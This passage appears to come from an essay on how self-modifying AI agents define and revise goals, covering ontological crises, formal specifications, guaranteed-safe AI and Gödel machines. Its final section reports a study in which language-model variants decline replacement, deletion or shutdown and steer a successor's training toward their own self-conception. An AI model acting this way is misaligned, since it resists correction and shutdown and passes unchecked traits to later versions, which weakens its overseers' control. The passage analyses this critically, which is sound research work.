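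Now suppose the old goal was to stand in the third cell. The same match gives the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to cell 4. This is right if its owner wanted it next to the right end, to hold a door, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left end, near a power socket, because that is still cell 3. Both reasons lead to the same utility function in the four-cell model, so nobody can tell from the function which one she had. The match depends only on how the agent moves and what it sees, so it would be the same for any goal.

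De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He suggests that programmers could translate a utility function into a family of models before switching the agent on. The designers of a Gödel machine could do something similar by writing the matching rule into u. The machine could then prove theorems about the translated goal, but the rule itself would be one of its axioms.

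A goal defined by inputs avoids the crisis because the possible inputs stay the same when the model changes. Hutter's AIXI has such a goal, as do Schmidhuber's examples in which reward comes from input signals. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

Matching can translate only distinctions that the old utility function already made. If that function gave the same utility whether or not a neighbour was frightened, matching cannot add a penalty for fear.

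### Writing the missing definition

People can write a formula for the new concept themselves, or ask an AI system to write one from their description. A proof checker can then verify proofs about the formula, but it cannot check whether the formula means what they intended.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 2 metres away from people, and a language model writes this in Lean as d − 2 ≥ 0, where d is the distance in whole metres. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 2 is 0. The formula is therefore true at every distance, and a one-line proof shows that any robot satisfies it, even one that hits people. The correct formula is d ≥ 2. Anyone who tries the original formula with d = 1 will notice the mistake, because they already know that 1 metre is too close. Such tests help less with a concept like fear, where people may not think of the difficult cases or may disagree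 about them.

Formal statements often fail to match the informal ones, even in mathematics, where informal statements are unusually precise. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues re-examined miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems with Lean versions, and found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements in more than half of the problems. They also tested AI systems on translating problems into Lean and proving them, giving credit only if the proof answered the original question. The best success rate was about 36 per cent. Earlier work had reported 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof, which together would suggest about 67 per cent.

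David Dalrymple and colleagues build an approach to safety around formal descriptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they call for systems with three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

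The guarantee holds relative to the world model. An acceptance rule based on it would require less than a target theorem does. For example, a new controller for a warehouse robot would have to keep the probability of hitting someone below a set limit, but nobody would have to prove that installing it was better than waiting for another controller.

A common objection is that this only moves the difficulty into the model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can be no stronger than the models and data behind them, and that good enough models and data are out of reach for many of the dangers people worry about. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research directions, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging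 to construct".

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a partial answer. The world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. It can also include impossible outcomes, as long as it includes every possible one, because a guarantee that covers every outcome in the model then covers everything that could happen.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot needs half a second to stop, and must be standing still before anyone reaches it. If people in the model can move at up to 10 metres a second, the robot must start braking when someone is 5 metres away (ignoring the distance the robot itself travels while stopping). This needs no theory of human behaviour, but in a busy warehouse the robot might hardly ever move. A limit of 2 metres a second would reduce the distance to 1 metre, but the guarantee would no longer cover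 someone who runs.

This answer works for collisions because position and speed are easy to express in formulas, but it does not supply a formula for fear. The *Singapore Consensus* illustrates the problem when it discusses turning what a machine has learned into verified code. A physicist who has discovered a way to steer a rocket can usually program it, but she could not write down how she recognises her mother. The document describes such techniques as a form of capability reduction because an AI system may be able to put only part of its knowledge into verified code.

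A Gödel machine needs a reason to install even a good definition. The designers could stop the machine and restart it with new axioms, but then they would be approving the change themselves. They could instead include an axiom at the start that covers later definitions, stating, for example, that installing any package of axioms digitally signed by the design team raises the expected total reward by 20 units, and that waiting gains nothing. The machine could then prove that it should install the next signed package, even though its current language could not express what the new symbols mean.

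In this way a new concept can pass Schmidhuber's acceptance rule without any change to the rule. However, the designers assumed that the team's definitions are good, and the machine has no proof of it. The 20 units are also measured by the old utility function u, so the axiom would be false if a package protected the neighbours but reduced the old reward.

### Letting a system extend its own theory

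Hegelich and colleagues want the system to produce the extension itself. They criticise the Gödel machine for ignoring a useful change whenever its axioms cannot decide whether the change is useful, and for discarding the unfinished proof. They propose to learn from the unfinished proof instead:

1. The system tries to prove or refute a sentence x and gets stuck. By then it has proved that x is equivalent to some combination of other undecided sentences, b₁ to bₘ.
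2. It records the unfinished attempt as something it can reason about.
3. It chooses one of the undecided sentences, b, and forms two candidate theories. One adds b to the axioms and the other adds ¬b.
4. It rejects unsuitable candidates and commits itself to one of the rest, without a proof in the old theory that this one is best.

In the earlier example of the consistency check, x is the statement "deleting the check raises utility". A proves that x is equivalent to Con(A) but cannot decide it. The candidates are A + Con(A) and A + ¬Con(A). A machine that adopts A + Con(A) can delete the useless check.

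Hegelich and colleagues prove that if x is undecidable, at least one of the sentences b₁ to bₘ is too, because a theory that decided all of them would also decide x. They also prove that the system has no general way to determine which of the sentences are undecidable. If b is undecidable, both candidate theories are consistent, but if b has a proof that the system has not found yet, adding ¬b makes the theory inconsistent.

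These results are correct but weaker than they may sound. The paper excludes x and ¬x from the list of undecided sentences, because the attempt is supposed to uncover a deeper question, but it does not exclude "x and 0 = 0", which is only a longer way of writing x.

The commitment in the last step is the larger problem. The new theory has to be consistent, describe the old one, and decide something the old one could not. If A is consistent, A + ¬Con(A) meets all these conditions. A machine that adopted it would wrongly conclude that the useless check will eventually succeed and, as with the earlier false axiom about arithmetic, no contradiction would reveal the mistake. The paper says that the system's purposes should guide its choice and acknowledges that extensions can fail, but it gives no rule that would favour the true theory over the false one.

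The construction does not produce a new concept either. A proof attempt can get stuck only at sentences the old language can express, so it never gets stuck at a sentence about fear. Recording the attempt doesn't help, because the old theory can already describe its own proofs. The paper says the new theory's extra vocabulary can express new purposes, but assumes this vocabulary without showing where it would come from. Like the reflection principles discussed earlier, the added axioms can settle old questions but leave the machine with the same concepts.

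The paper's main theorem concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The theorem assumes that each new theory in a series contains some information that the earlier ones do not determine, and shows that no fixed program can generate such a series without outside information. Suppose the program and its starting data take 10,000 bits, and each extension adds at least one new bit. After 20,000 extensions, the history must contain at least 20,000 bits. But the program can reproduce the whole history from these 10,000 bits and the number of extensions, which takes about 29 bits to encode. The history therefore contains at most about 10,029 bits, which contradicts the 20,000 required.

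The proof is sound, but it applies to every individual agent that receives nothing from outside, including, as Hegelich and colleagues accept, one built to their own design. A Gödel machine does receive inputs and can turn them into theorems. Hegelich and colleagues hope to escape the limit by connecting different agents through a shared memory that can grow indefinitely. Such a memory can stop a group from repeating itself, but if the agents are fixed programs with no other source of information, the theorem still applies to the group.

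New information need not include a new concept. A system that tossed a coin every day and added the result to its axioms would satisfy the theorem's assumption, but it would learn only the results of the tosses. The definition of a Turing machine fits on a page, yet it changed what mathematicians could prove.

### Judging changes in ordinary language

A language model can apply a concept without a formal definition of it. Given the criterion "I should become only what I would endorse on reflection" and a description of a proposed change, it can output yes or no to whether the change meets the criterion. The output will depend partly on what the model learned about itself in training.

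Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this influence. They trained five openly available models to use "I" for one of five things: the model's weights, the running process, the whole family of related models, the goal, or the preferences. Each of the 25 resulting variants learned from 1,200 questions and answers about what it is, what counts as the same individual, and when that individual ends. Under one definition, for example, the model is its weight file and ends when those exact parameters no longer exist anywhere. Hao and Ho filtered out any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

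They then asked each variant to approve or decline several changes to its own deployment. One proposal was to install new parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. The table shows how often the five models declined on average, calculated from the individual results in the paper.

| Proposed change | Untrained models (%) | Variants that identify with what would end (%) | Other four variants (%) |
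|---|---|---|---|
| Replace and delete the weights | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| End the running process | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Retire the model family | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Replace the goal | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Replace the preferences | 97 | 91 | 67 |

In every row, the variants that identified with the thing under threat declined more often than the other variants, but they declined more often than the untrained models only in the first three rows. Hao and Ho report increases over the untrained models of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points, but their individual results give 18, 32, 43, 0 and −6. The reported figures are much closer to the differences between the last two columns, so they probably come from that comparison.

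The untrained averages are also uncertain. One of the five untrained models refused to answer most of these questions, and its rate for replacing the weights is based on nine answers out of 64. Individual models sometimes changed in the opposite direction. Untrained Gemma declined every proposal to end its process, but after being trained to identify with that process, it declined only 22 per cent of the time.

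The variants' answers also followed from the definitions in a scenario that the training never mentioned, in which the operator would shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to a replacement. Variants that identified with their weights approved this 74 per cent of the time if the replacement had the same weights, but only 18 per cent of the time if it was an unrelated model. Those that identified with their running process approved only 11 and 5 per cent of the time respectively, since that process would end in either case.

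So a self-theory in ordinary language can affect which changes a system accepts. The experiment cannot show whether those changes are the right ones, because Hao and Ho deliberately removed any practical reason to prefer one answer. For instance, in the scenarios about replacing weights, goals or preferences, both the old and new versions meet the team's requirements. The variants disagreed about the same proposals because they had learned different definitions of "I", and the experiment offers no standard for choosing among those definitions.

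The evidence also has practical limits, because Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, and the models chose between options in imaginary situations where they could not carry anything out. A statistical acceptance rule could use the models' answers as its score, as it could use people's answers, and its guarantee would have the same limit.

The self-conceptions also affected how the models would train a successor. Hao and Ho let each variant decide how much of the successor's training material should teach each self-conception. Depending on the variant, an average of 67 to 88 per cent of responses gave half the material to the variant's own self-conception. In a separate scenario, variants that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of responses, compared with 4 per cent for the untrained models.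 The scenario contains no instruction against this and leaves the decision to the model, although Hao and Ho describe the choice as going against the operator's instruction.

If a real system chose its successors in this way, each version could pass a mistaken idea of what it is to the next. The new version would then judge proposed corrections by that same mistaken idea.
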